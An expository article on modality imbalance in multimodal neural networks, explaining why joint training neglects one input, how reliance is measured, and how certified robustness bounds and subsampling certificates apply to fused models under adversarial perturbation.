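# Modality imbalance and the limits of adversarial training for multimodal networks

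## How fused networks come to rely on one input

A multimodal neural network makes a single prediction from two or more kinds of input, called modalities. These can include audio, video, text, camera images, and lidar scans, which measure distances with a laser. Engineers combine modalities because one often supplies what another lacks. A microphone can pick up a dog barking outside the camera's frame, and lidar can measure the distance to a pedestrian who appears in the camera image only as a dark smudge. But training often leaves the network relying mainly on one modality, a problem called modality imbalance. This lowers accuracy and can help an attacker, who may need to tamper with only one input to defeat the whole model.

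### Where the inputs meet

A network of this kind is called a fusion network, and *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) distinguishes three designs by where the fusion happens. Early fusion merges the modalities into one feature vector at the input layer. Joint fusion, which most other authors call intermediate fusion, first passes each modality through its own layers (an encoder) and merges the resulting features inside the network. Late fusion trains a separate model for each modality and merges only their predictions.

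Much of the research on imbalance uses "late fusion" in a different sense, to mean a network whose encoders stay separate until they feed a single classifier near the end, with all parts trained together on one loss. Imbalance concerns networks whose parts train together. Models that train separately have no shared loss, so neither can hold back the other.

### Attacks and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model err. Researchers usually define "small" with a budget ε, which lets the attacker add any perturbation δ whose size is at most ε. Size can mean the Euclidean length of δ (its ℓ2 norm) or the largest change to any single number in the input (its ℓ∞ norm). The attacker wants the δ within this budget that maximises the model's loss.

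Nobody can find that δ exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate it, most often with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input and takes a short step of length α in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the allowed region, PGD moves back to the nearest allowed point, an operation written Π below. In the ℓ2 version,

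$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha \, \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}\right),$$

and the attacker repeats this for some tens of steps. PGD can miss the worst perturbation, so accuracy under PGD is an optimistic figure.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. It looks for model parameters θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \right],$$

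where f is the network, y the true label and L the loss. PGD handles the inner maximisation approximately, and ordinary gradient descent on θ handles the outer minimisation.

A single-source attack perturbs one modality and leaves the others clean. A joint attack perturbs all of them, under either one shared budget or a separate budget for each. With equal budgets, an ideal joint attack does at least as much damage as any single-source attack, because the joint attacker can choose to perturb only one input. However, a joint attack requires more access, and someone who can play a sound near a microphone may be unable to alter the video feed.

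Worst single-source accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy when a tester attacks each modality in turn. It is the figure to check when somebody reports having fixed an imbalance. Suppose an audio-video model has 20% accuracy under an attack on audio and 60% under an attack on video, and retraining swaps the two figures. Tests that used only audio attacks would show accuracy tripling, and the average over the two attacks would still be 40%. But an attacker who switches to video does as well as before, and only the minimum, still 20%, reflects this. The minimum also depends on the attack budgets. The same ε is not obviously the same amount of tampering on a sound spectrogram as on a stack of video frames, so comparisons make sense only between models tested with the same pair of budgets.

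### Why joint training neglects a modality

The problem first became clear in video classification, where adding inputs to a network lowered its accuracy. In *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019) trained networks on Kinetics, a benchmark of 260,000 clips in 400 classes of human action. A network that saw only the video frames reached 72.6% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 71.4% with audio added, 71.3% with optical flow (a map of the motion between frames), and 70.0% with both. The larger networks could in principle have matched the frames-only network by setting their classifiers' weights on the extra features to zero, but training did not find that solution.

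Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting, because their joint networks had higher training accuracy than the frames-only network but lower validation accuracy. The audio-video network overfit partly because it had nearly twice as many parameters, and partly because audio overfits sooner than video, so no single training schedule suits both. Standard methods for reducing overfitting helped little. With dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the joint network ended only 0.3 points above the frames-only network. Wang and colleagues' own method, Gradient-Blending, reweights the losses according to how fast each modality overfits.

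Overfitting accounts for the lost accuracy, but it does not yet say why one encoder should stay poorly trained. For that it helps to follow the gradient. Take a two-class problem and a network that adds up a score from audio and a score from video. Let s be the total lead of the right class over the wrong one. The standard cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), and every gradient that flows back to either encoder carries the same factor, 1/(1 + e^s), which is the probability the network still assigns to the wrong class. Now let audio learn first, with video contributing nothing so far:

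| Lead from audio alone | Probability on the wrong class | Gradient factor for video, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.119 | 24% |
| 4 | 0.018 | 3.6% |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.5% |

The video encoder has learned equally little in every row, but audio has already lowered the loss, so hardly any error is left for video to learn from. In principle, video could still learn from the clips that audio gets wrong, because these produce large gradients. But a big network can memorise its training set, and once the audio encoder has memorised the difficult clips, their gradients shrink too. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem along these lines for networks that concatenate two encoders' features: the two branches share one error signal, and a modality that is far ahead early in training suppresses the gradient that reaches the other.

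Joint training can leave a model unable to use much of the information in one input. *Beyond Forced Modality Balance* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Kinetics-Sounds, a set of about 19,000 clips in 34 classes. After ordinary joint training, the full model scored 64.61%, audio alone 52.03% and video alone 35.47%. The paper's own training method raised the video-only score to 60.17%, so the frames did contain the information that ordinary training had missed.

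In *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) similarly hypothesize that a network comes to rely on whichever modality it learns from fastest and then does not learn the others. Their starkest example uses pairs of handwritten digits, one image in grey and one in colour. The colour almost determines the label in the training set but not in the validation set. A network trained only on the grey images reached 99.14% accuracy, while the joint network, trained on the same grey images plus the coloured ones, reached 45.26%.

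They also found that stronger L1 regularisation, which penalises large weights and is a standard treatment for overfitting, made the imbalance worse. Overfitting alone doesn't easily explain this result.

Differences in how quickly a network learns from each input cannot fully explain the imbalance. Wu and colleagues trained networks on two identical copies of one input, so neither was easier to learn. Across runs with different learning rates and random starting weights, the imbalance was spread evenly around zero, which means chance determined which copy a network favoured. With two different inputs, the runs favoured one of them on average.

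Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, worked out how chance can decide which input a fused network comes to rely on. They analyzed a very simple fusion network that has one layer of neurons per modality, with the outputs summed and the classifier's weights fixed at 1. In their artificial data, each of K classes has a characteristic feature in each modality, and with a small probability μ_r the feature in modality r is too faint to identify the class. A network trained on modality r alone ends with a test error of about μ_r, which is roughly the lowest the data allow.

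Joint training amplifies small initial differences between the encoders. Γ measures how well an encoder's best neuron matches the feature of a given class. Early in training, each step adds roughly ηAΓ^(q−1) to Γ, where η is the learning rate, A is roughly constant and q is at least 3. An encoder whose random initial weights happen to match slightly better therefore improves faster, and by the time it has learned its feature, the other encoder has barely changed. The loss then starts to fall substantially, and the slower encoder stays near its initial state until training has almost converged. A modality with a stronger signal is more likely to be learned first, but even a much weaker one has some chance. The fused network's test error is then about p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂, where p_r is the probability that modality r is learned first and μ_r is the error rate of a network trained on that modality alone.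 Because this is a weighted average, the fused network does no better than the best single-input network.

Huang and colleagues prove that the losing encoder, tested by itself, has an error of at least 1/K, which they mistakenly describe as close to random guessing. Random guessing among K classes is wrong with probability 1 − 1/K, whereas an encoder that fails completely on one class and gets the rest right has an error of 1/K. The theorem therefore guarantees that the encoder neglects individual classes. Their experiment with images and text shows a similar pattern, in which the image encoder's accuracy after joint training fell to zero on particular classes, such as "fabric", that it could handle when it trained alone.

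Equal inputs do not prevent the problem in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) used stereo and multi-view images, which are inputs of the same kind and equally informative, and still found that the early part of training determines how the network combines them. The paper warns against training one modality first and adding pretrained encoders for the others later, because the resulting network fails to capture information that only the combination carries. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, take their theory as support for pretrained encoders. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the network in Huang and colleagues' theory simply adds two scores. It could not use much of that combined information anyway, so the theory does not address its loss.

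The depth of the fusion layer, where the branches meet, also affects reliance on one input. In deep linear networks, which have no nonlinearities between layers and so allow exact analysis, joint training can pass through a unimodal phase in which the network has learned from only one input. This phase lasts longer when the fusion layer is deeper. If the network has more parameters than the data can determine, the bias towards one input can become permanent.

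*A Closer Look at Multimodal Representation Collapse* (2025) attributes the reliance on one input to the fusion layers and to neural networks' general tendency towards simple, low-rank solutions, rather than to competition between encoders. On this account, single neurons in the fusion layers come to respond to features of several modalities at once, which entangles those features. Both explanations may well be true of the same network. If so, only evening out the encoders' learning speeds would leave part of the problem in place.

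### Measuring preference

A trained model's modality preference is its heavier reliance on one modality. It can be measured by removing a modality and seeing how far accuracy falls. Lu and colleagues used this method on CASIA-SURF, a face dataset with colour, depth and infrared images. Their model scored 98.12% with all three inputs, 97.79% without colour and 92.24% without depth, so it preferred depth. With colour alone it scored 80.10%, whereas a network trained only on colour reached 91.06%. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See-Saw Modality Balance*, blanked out either the image or the text in three image-text tasks. Their model relied on the image to classify food and on the text to recognise hateful memes, but showed no clear preference on film posters with plot summaries.

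There are several ways to normalise an accuracy drop. Wu and colleagues' conditional utilisation rate is the fraction of a branch's accuracy that is lost when the branch no longer receives information from the other modality. For a network that recognises hand gestures, the rate was 0.63 for depth and 0.01 for colour video, so the colour video contributed almost nothing. *Perceptual Score* (2021) uses a similar normalised drop, which can be negative when a modality lowers the model's accuracy.

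All these measures need some way of "removing" an input, but a black image or an empty string is unlike anything in the model's training data, so part of the drop may be a reaction to the unfamiliar input. Permutation avoids this by swapping inputs between examples. Each example might get another example's audio, for instance, so that every input is realistic but the pairing is wrong. *SHAPE* (2022) points out a flaw in this method. Some of the swapped clips come from the right class and some from a wrong one, and the two cases push the score in opposite directions, so neither effect is visible in the total.

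*MM-SHAP* (2022) measures how much a model relies on text and on vision without using accuracy, so it works equally well when the model is wrong. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Here the players are pieces of the input, such as words and image patches. Each piece's value is the average change in the model's output when that piece is added to the possible subsets of the other pieces. The values are summed separately for words and patches, and the two sums are compared to give a percentage for each modality.

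*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (2025) uses information theory to split the information in the inputs into what is unique to each modality, what they share, and what appears only when they are combined. The contribution of modality i is its unique information divided by the total unique information, $C_i = U_i / \sum_j U_j$. This measure needs no perturbed inputs. Because it leaves out shared information, the score for two inputs that largely repeat each other is a ratio of small numbers and is probably not very reliable.

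Lu and colleagues compute a score from the input images alone, as a ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency content, because networks tend to learn coarse patterns first. On CASIA-SURF, it ranks depth first and colour last, in agreement with the removal test. But because the score doesn't depend on the model, it can't show whether a change in training has altered which input the model relies on.

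A more general worry is that scores may not be comparable across modalities. In *Balancing Multimodal Learning via Functional Progress*, Gu, Wan and colleagues (2026) saved 50 checkpoints of one audio-video model during training. From each checkpoint, they trained for ten more epochs, either as before or with a correction based on an imbalance score. Late in training, two existing scores still showed audio well ahead of video, but corrections based on them now lowered accuracy. The scores apparently reflected a lasting difference between audio and video rather than a lag that needed correcting. Gu and colleagues instead compare each modality with itself. They measure how much its current updates change the model's output, relative to the change at the same loss when that modality is trained alone. On this measure, the gap between audio and video closed over time and eventually reversed.

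### Reliance is not vulnerability

None of these scores measures how easily an attacker can exploit an input. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, supply the notation to say why. For a network that concatenates the features of two encoders and applies a linear classifier, the lead of the true class over a rival class is

$$c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta.$$

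Here ζ is the unimodal margin, the distance of one modality's representation from the boundary between the two classes; c is the weight of that modality in the decision; and β is a constant. τ is an upper bound on how much the margin can change per unit of input perturbation. The product cτ is the modality's vulnerability indicator, and Yang and colleagues use it to construct a lower bound on the perturbation a model can withstand.

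Removing a modality eliminates roughly the whole term cζ, while a perturbation of size ε shifts that term by at most cτε. Reliance and vulnerability often go together because the weight c appears in both expressions. On Kinetics-Sounds, Yang and colleagues found that PGD attacks on audio did more damage than attacks on video, both for ordinary joint training and for three robust training methods. But reliance and vulnerability need not go together, because τ appears only in the second expression. Training favours an input that separates the classes well, whether or not a small perturbation can disrupt it.

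In one example model, audio has weight 3, margin 2 and τ = 1, video has weight 1, margin 2 and τ = 5, and β is zero. Audio supplies 6 of the 8 points of lead, so a removal test will show that the model relies mainly on audio. But the indicator is 3 for audio and 5 for video, and if the margins move as fast as τ allows, a perturbation of size 1.6 on video is enough to erase the lead, compared with about 2.7 on audio. If the model is rebalanced so that both weights are 2, each input supplies 4 points and the preference for audio disappears. The lead is still 8, but video's indicator doubles to 10, so a perturbation of 0.8 on video is now enough to erase the lead.

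## A bound on the perturbation a fused model can withstand

Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the size of any perturbation that changes a fused model's prediction. The bound applies to networks whose encoders stay separate until a single linear classifier combines their features. Its short derivation shows how reliance on one input weakens a model and how correcting that reliance can go too far.

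### From the score to the radius

Call the two encoders φ₁ and φ₂. The classifier has a row of weights for each class k and modality m, plus a bias, and its score for class k is

$$h_k(x) = W_k^{(1)}\phi_1(x_1) + W_k^{(2)}\phi_2(x_2) + b_k.$$

Take an input that the model correctly assigns to class y, and pick a rival class j. The lead of y over j depends only on the differences between the two classes' weights and biases, so define

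$$c_m = \big\|W_y^{(m)} - W_j^{(m)}\big\|_2, \qquad \zeta_m = \frac{\big(W_y^{(m)} - W_j^{(m)}\big)\,\phi_m(x_m)}{c_m}, \qquad \beta = b_y - b_j.$$

The lead is then S = c₁ζ₁ + c₂ζ₂ + β, as at the end of the previous section. Yang and colleagues call c the integration factor. The unimodal margin ζ is negative when a modality on its own favours the rival class.

The cap τ on how fast a margin can change is known as a Lipschitz constant.

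For j to overtake y, the lead has to pass through zero, so the attacker must remove all of S. The bias term β doesn't depend on the input, which means that the whole loss has to come from the two margins. Let x′ be a perturbed input at which y and j tie, let δ₁ and δ₂ be the changes to the two inputs, and let δ be both changes together. Then

$$\begin{aligned} S &= c_1\big[\zeta_1(x_1)-\zeta_1(x_1')\big] + c_2\big[\zeta_2(x_2)-\zeta_2(x_2')\big] \\ &\le \eta_1\|\delta_1\|_2 + \eta_2\|\delta_2\|_2 \\ &\le \sqrt{\eta_1^2+\eta_2^2}\;\|\delta\|_2 , \end{aligned}$$

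where η = cτ is the vulnerability indicator (and no longer a learning rate). The second line uses the Lipschitz constants. The third uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which becomes an equality when the attacker divides the perturbation between the inputs in proportion to η₁ and η₂. Dividing through gives the bound for a joint attack:

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; R_{\text{joint}} = \frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{\sqrt{\eta_1^2 + \eta_2^2}}.$$

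No perturbation smaller than R_joint can make j overtake y. If this holds for every rival class, R_joint is a certified radius, meaning a perturbation size below which the prediction provably cannot change. In their proof, Yang and colleagues also show that neither margin rises under the smallest successful attack, but this step is unnecessary for the bound because a difference is never larger than its absolute value.

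In a single-source attack on modality m, the other input stays clean and its term disappears from the second line, which leaves

$$R_m = \frac{c_1\zeta_1 + c_2\zeta_2 + \beta}{\eta_m}.$$

The numerator is the same for both inputs, so the input with the larger η has the smaller radius. The three radii satisfy 1/R²_joint = 1/R₁² + 1/R₂², so the joint radius is less than the smaller single-input radius but at least 1/√2 times it. When one η is much larger than the other, the joint radius is nearly equal to that input's radius, and an attacker gains almost nothing by also perturbing the other input.

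With more than two modalities, the numerator and the sum under the root simply gain a term for each.

### How preference lowers the radius

Suppose that audio is modality 1, video is modality 2, the model prefers audio, and β is zero. The radius for an attack on audio then splits into two parts:

$$R_1 = \frac{\zeta_1}{\tau_1} + \frac{c_2}{c_1}\cdot\frac{\zeta_2}{\tau_1}.$$

The first part is the radius the model would have if it used only audio. The second is the protection that clean video adds. A preference for audio shrinks this protection because joint training leaves the video encoder undertrained, which keeps ζ₂ small, and because the classifier gives audio the larger weight, which makes c₂/c₁ small. A model with a strong preference for audio is therefore hardly better protected against an attack on audio than a model with no video input.

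A large c₁ is harmful only when the preferred input also has a large τ₁, because c₁ multiplies both the lead that audio supplies and the damage an audio attack can do.

There are two obvious remedies: give video more weight, or improve its margin. They have different effects.

### A worked example

The following original calculation uses invented numbers and is not a result from Yang and colleagues. Let audio have margin ζ₁ = 1 and τ₁ = 3, and let video have margin ζ₂ = 0.4 and τ₂ = 5, so that video is both the weaker and the more fragile input. The bias is zero. Multiplying both integration factors by the same number changes none of the radii, so only their ratio r = c₂/c₁ matters.

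| r | Video's share of the lead | Radius, attack on audio | Radius, attack on video | Radius, joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9% | **0.367** | 0.880 | 0.338 |
| 0.6 | 19% | **0.413** | **0.413** | 0.292 |
| 1 | 29% | 0.467 | **0.280** | 0.240 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 0.667 | **0.160** | 0.156 |

Bold marks the smaller single-source radius, which is the one that matters if the attacker can choose which input to perturb. Raising r from 0.25 to 0.6 increases this radius from 0.367 to 0.413. Above 0.6, video becomes the easier target and the radius shrinks. At r = 2.5 the imbalance toward audio is gone and both inputs contribute equally to the score, but the smaller radius is only 0.160, less than half its value at r = 0.25. A model that used only audio would have a radius of 0.333, and any r above about 0.79 gives a smaller radius than that.

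As long as both margins are positive, raising r increases the radius for audio and decreases the radius for video. The smaller of the two is therefore largest where they are equal, at η₁ = η₂, or r = τ₁/τ₂. The margins don't appear in this ratio. With the margins fixed, the best weighting therefore equalises the vulnerability indicators, not the contributions. The radius there is ζ₁/τ₁ + ζ₂/τ₂, which here is 0.333 + 0.080.

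The best weighting for joint attacks is instead r = ζ₂τ₁²/(ζ₁τ₂²), which here equals 0.144 and gives a joint radius of 0.343. Raising r to 0.6 increases the smaller single-source radius from 0.353 to 0.413 but reduces the joint radius to 0.292. No single weighting is best against both single-source and joint attacks, so a designer has to decide which to prepare for.

If the weights stay at r = 0.25 and video's margin doubles to 0.8, the radius for audio rises from 0.367 to 0.400, the radius for video from 0.880 to 0.960, and the joint radius from 0.338 to 0.369. A larger margin raises all three because it increases the shared numerator and leaves the denominators unchanged. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) draws the same conclusion from a version of the bound written in terms of each modality's confidence.

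This result depends on τ₂ staying at 5. An encoder can double its margin by doubling all its features, but that also doubles τ₂. The radius for video then falls from 0.880 to 0.480, just as it would if the classifier doubled video's weight. A paper that reports larger margins for the neglected input therefore shows little about robustness unless it also reports how τ changed.

These figures are also lower bounds. The real model may withstand more, since its margins need not fall as fast as τ allows, and the gap between the actual rate and that limit may differ for audio and video. Equalising η maximises the guaranteed radius but may not maximise accuracy under PGD.

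### When the bound is a guarantee

The bound certifies a prediction only if it holds against every rival class. Yang and colleagues state it for the "closest" rival j, which must be the class whose boundary the attacker reaches first. Nobody knows that class in advance, and it may not be the runner-up, because c and τ vary from one rival to another. Suppose the runner-up trails by 2 points with an η of 4, and a lower-ranked class trails by 3 points with an η of 10. The radii are 0.5 and 0.3, so a certified radius based on the runner-up would be too large.

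One solution is to compute the radius for every rival and keep the smallest. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, do this for networks with one input, checking each rival against its own Lipschitz bound. Another is to use a single constant that covers all pairs of classes, as Zhang and Zhang (2026) do in *SAGG* for the same fusion design that Yang and colleagues study. They define L_m as the encoder's Lipschitz constant times the largest factor by which the classifier's block of weights for modality m can stretch a vector. Their single-source radius is the lead over the best rival divided by 2L_m. This radius is valid but conservative. The general theorem in Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, has √2 in place of 2, because a perturbation that moves one score by the maximum can't move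 another as far.

A certificate also guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that if the model is confidently wrong, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong. The usual summary figure is therefore certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε.

#### Finding a true upper bound on τ

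The hardest requirement to meet is that τ be a true upper bound. If the τ in the formula is half the real value, the computed radius is twice as large as it should be, and attacks within it can succeed.

The margin ζ is the encoder's feature vector measured along one direction, so it cannot change faster than the features do. A valid bound on that rate is easy to get, because the encoder's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. The constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix for a linear layer, and 1 for the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. But this product is usually far too large. It is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most, throughout the encoder. If each of ten layers stretches a perturbation by half its maximum, the product overstates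 the total by a factor of 1,024, and the certified radius is too small by the same factor.

One can also estimate τ from the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. This estimate is much smaller than the layer product, but it is a lower bound on the true constant, and a certificate needs an upper bound. The estimate can still help in comparing models, since *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024), which compares it with the layer product, reports that it tracked measured robust accuracy well in two families of networks.

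Zhang and Zhang's experiments run into this problem. Their training method skips examples in which one input looks corrupted, and on Kinetics-Sounds they report a mean certified radius of 0.185, against 0.073 for ordinary joint training. They estimate the Lipschitz constants behind these figures by power iteration on the encoders' Jacobians. Power iteration finds the most a matrix can stretch a vector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix, and the result approaches the true value from below. A Jacobian also describes the network at only one input, while τ has to hold over all the inputs an attacker could reach. The theorem is sound, and the ranking of the methods may well be right, but 0.185 is only an estimate of a certified radius.

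Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, examined CLEVER, a score meant to estimate the smallest perturbation that could fool a model. The score was too high for models with gradient masking, where gradients give attackers little guidance. In Goodfellow's words, "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." Security requires a lower bound on the smallest harmful perturbation, which a certificate provides, but a successful attack gives only an upper bound.

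Tobler and colleagues showed that an incorrect Lipschitz constant can lead a certifier to label vulnerable images as robust. They trained an ordinary network to recognise handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of one layer and doubled those of the next. These changes cancel out, so the network behaved as before. But a normalisation bug made an existing certifier compute tiny Lipschitz constants for the altered network, and it reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust to perturbations of size 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks of that size on 8,682 of the certified images.

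Their own certifier computes layer constants with Gram iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix M with MᵀM and approaches the largest singular value from above. They proved the code correct with a program verifier. On a digit network trained to have small Lipschitz constants, it certified 95.74% of test predictions at a radius of 0.3. Attacks showed that the true share of robust predictions was at most 1.72 percentage points higher, so a valid bound can be tight when the network is trained for it. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, their network was 57.7% accurate and had a certified robust accuracy of only 35.95% at a radius of 0.141.

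Certification researchers therefore design the network around the bound. Brau and colleagues survey ways to build each layer so that its constant is at most 1, for example by keeping its weight matrix orthogonal, and then to train the network for large margins. Applied to both encoders of a fusion network, this would make Yang and colleagues' bound easy to compute, since each τ would be at most 1. It would be harder with transformers, because their attention layers multiply the input by itself, so the layers' sensitivity grows with the size of the input and has no global limit. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has yet certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

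Yang and colleagues acknowledge that τ takes a lot of computation, and their training procedure, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training, uses a modified classifier and a bound changed to match.

#### When the inputs mix earlier

If the inputs meet before the final classifier, each branch's margin depends on both of them. Yang and colleagues extend the bound to this case by giving every branch two constants. Write τ_ab for how fast branch a's margin can change when an attacker perturbs input b. The indicators become

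$$\eta_1 = c_1\tau_{11} + c_2\tau_{21}, \qquad \eta_2 = c_1\tau_{12} + c_2\tau_{22}.$$

An attack on audio can now do damage through the video branch, so lowering the weight of the audio branch no longer removes the model's exposure to audio. In the example above, suppose both cross terms, τ₂₁ and τ₁₂, equal 1. At r = 0.6, the indicators rise from 3 and 3 to 3.6 and 4, and the smaller single-source radius falls from 0.413 to 0.310. The best ratio shifts to r = 0.5, where the radius is 0.343. Whether mixing the inputs earlier is worth this reduction in the radius depends on how much it increases the margins.

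#### Comparing different kinds of input

The joint radius adds the squared change in a spectrogram to the squared change in an image, and these have no common unit. Even the advice to equalise η depends on the choice of units. If an engineer multiplies the spectrogram's values by ten and divides the first layer's weights by ten, the model makes the same predictions, but τ₁ drops from 3 to 0.3, the radius for audio becomes ten times larger, and the ratio that equalises η falls from 0.6 to 0.06.

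It helps to set a separate budget for each input, ε₁ for audio and ε₂ for video, based on what an attacker could plausibly do. The model is safe from either single-source attack if η₁ε₁ and η₂ε₂ are both smaller than S, and safe from a simultaneous attack if their sum is smaller than S. The products ηε don't depend on units. The weighting that best protects against the worst single-source attack makes these products equal, so if the video budget is twice the audio budget, the best r in the example is 0.3 instead of 0.6.

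Single-source certificates also cannot simply be combined, because the condition is on the sum. At r = 0.6, the model withstands a perturbation of up to 0.413 on either input alone, but perturbations of 0.3 on both at once could reduce its lead of 1.24 points by up to 1.8 points.

The bound doesn't apply directly to text, because an attacker replaces or adds whole words and cannot move a word by a small distance. Yang and colleagues tested a model that classifies food from pictures and text, but ran gradient attacks only on the pictures.

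### Certifying by random subsampling

*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) avoids Lipschitz constants. It treats each modality as a list of basic elements, such as video frames, audio frames or pixels, and assumes that the attacker can change a limited number of elements in each list by any amount. The defence shows the model only a small random sample of elements from each modality, repeats this many times, and takes a majority vote. An altered element can influence a vote only if it is in the sample for that vote.

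Let modality i have n_i elements, of which the defence keeps k_i and the attacker modifies a_i. The probability that a sample contains no altered element is

$$Q = \prod_i \binom{n_i - a_i}{k_i} \Big/ \binom{n_i}{k_i}.$$

An attack can lower the leading label's probability by at most 1 − Q and raise the runner-up's by at most 1 − Q. The vote is therefore safe if the leading label is ahead by at least 2(1 − Q), apart from a negligible rounding term. Similar formulas cover attackers who add or delete elements.

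Wang, Fu and colleagues tested MMCert on RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions. Each clip had 108 video frames and 79,380 audio frames, and each sample kept 5 video frames and 1,000 audio frames. With 8 altered frames in each modality, MMCert certified correct predictions for more than 40% of the test clips. Randomized ablation, an older method for single inputs, certified none. To apply it, the researchers merged the video and audio frames into one list and sampled 3,000 elements. This meant it had to keep the same fraction of both modalities on average, whereas MMCert can set the two fractions separately.

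With 10 altered frames in each modality, MMCert's certified accuracy dropped to zero. Much of this drop comes from the number of votes rather than the emotion model. The formula gives a Q of about 0.54, so the leading label needs to be ahead by about 0.93. The experiment used 100 votes and a 99.9% confidence level. With RAVDESS's eight emotions, even a unanimous vote only guarantees that the leading label's probability is above about 0.91. More votes would raise this limit, but computing time would increase proportionally.

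The arithmetic resembles that of the margin bound. When few elements are altered and the samples are small, 1 − Q is roughly a₁k₁/n₁ + a₂k₂/n₂, the sum over the modalities of the attacker's budget times a rate. That rate, the sampled fraction k/n, replaces η and has the advantage that the designer sets it and knows it exactly. Wang, Fu and colleagues draw a similar practical lesson, recommending that designers sample less from the input that is easier to attack, provided that accuracy on clean inputs doesn't suffer. In their second experiment, on finding the road in colour and depth images from a car, they kept 10,000 pixels in total and varied the split. Keeping mostly colour pixels gave the best guarantee when the attacker could alter more depth pixels than colour pixels.

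The two certificates protect against different attacks. The margin bound covers small changes spread over the whole input, such as faint noise in every pixel, but replacing a single video frame with an unrelated picture would usually exceed its radius. MMCert covers the replaced frame, however different the new picture is, but not faint noise in every frame, because that alters every element. MMCert's budgets are also hard to compare across modalities, since 8 frames are 7% of the video in a RAVDESS clip but only 0.01% of the audio.

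The certificates also apply to different models. The margin bound applies to the fusion network itself, holds with certainty if τ is valid, and takes one pass through the network once the constants are known. MMCert works with any architecture, including the attention-based fusion in the RAVDESS experiment, for which the margin bound has no usable τ. But its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong and covers only the majority vote, which needs 100 passes, not the underlying model when it sees the full input. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) makes the same distinction for randomized smoothing, the broader family of methods that average a model's predictions over random changes to the input.

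Neither certificate covers an attacker who adds a few words to a text and faint noise to an image. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides one that does. The method randomly replaces words, adds random noise to the image, and calculates the worst effect that both kinds of attack together could have on the average prediction. The paper also proves that under smoothing, too, separate certificates for text and image do not amount to a joint one.

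They tested the method on a safety filter, using memes whose text and image the filter judged safe separately but unsafe together. On average, the joint certificate covered an image perturbation of size 3.76 combined with one added token (a word or piece of a word). Smoothing the image alone gave a radius of 3.99 but no protection against changes to the text. Subsampling in the style of MMCert certified none of these memes at any sampling rate. One likely reason is that a random fragment of the text and image rarely preserves the combination that makes a meme unsafe.

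The joint certificate was slow to compute, taking about 500 seconds per meme on a high-end graphics processor. The smoothed filter counted a meme as unsafe if more than 0.0046% of its noisy copies were classified as unsafe. This low threshold makes "unsafe" verdicts easy to certify, because an attacker has to get almost every noisy copy past the filter, but it also makes the filter more likely to flag harmless memes.

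## Three rebalancing methods under attack

According to the margin bound, a larger margin for the neglected input makes a model more robust, but extra weight on a fragile input can make it less robust. In 2024, Yang and colleagues attacked models trained with three rebalancing methods: Gradient Blending (GB), On-the-fly Gradient Modulation (OGM) and Prototypical Modal Rebalance (PMR). All three methods aim to improve accuracy on clean data, and none trains on adversarial examples. GB made models clearly more robust on two datasets, but on a third, all three methods produced less robust models than plain joint training did.

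### Gradient Blending

In GB, Wang and colleagues give each encoder a classifier of its own. An audio-video network then has three losses, one each for audio, video and the fused prediction, and it trains on their weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{blend}} = w_a L_a + w_v L_v + w_{av} L_{av}.$$

The video loss doesn't depend on audio, so the video encoder still has errors to learn from after audio has mastered the training set.

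The weights depend on how much each part overfits. Let O be the gap between validation loss and training loss. Over a few epochs, ΔO is the growth of this gap and ΔG is the fall in validation loss. The ratio |ΔO/ΔG| compares what the network learned about the training set alone with what it learned that also holds elsewhere. To estimate these quantities, GB starts from the current checkpoint, trains the audio, video and fused networks separately for a few epochs, and measures each one. It then sets

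$$w_i \propto \frac{\Delta G_i}{(\Delta O_i)^2}$$

and scales the weights to add up to 1. If the parts overfit independently of one another, these weights give the least expected squared overfitting for a given total gain. Wang and colleagues concede that the independence assumption fails when two parts overfit in much the same way, but blending them would then achieve little anyway.

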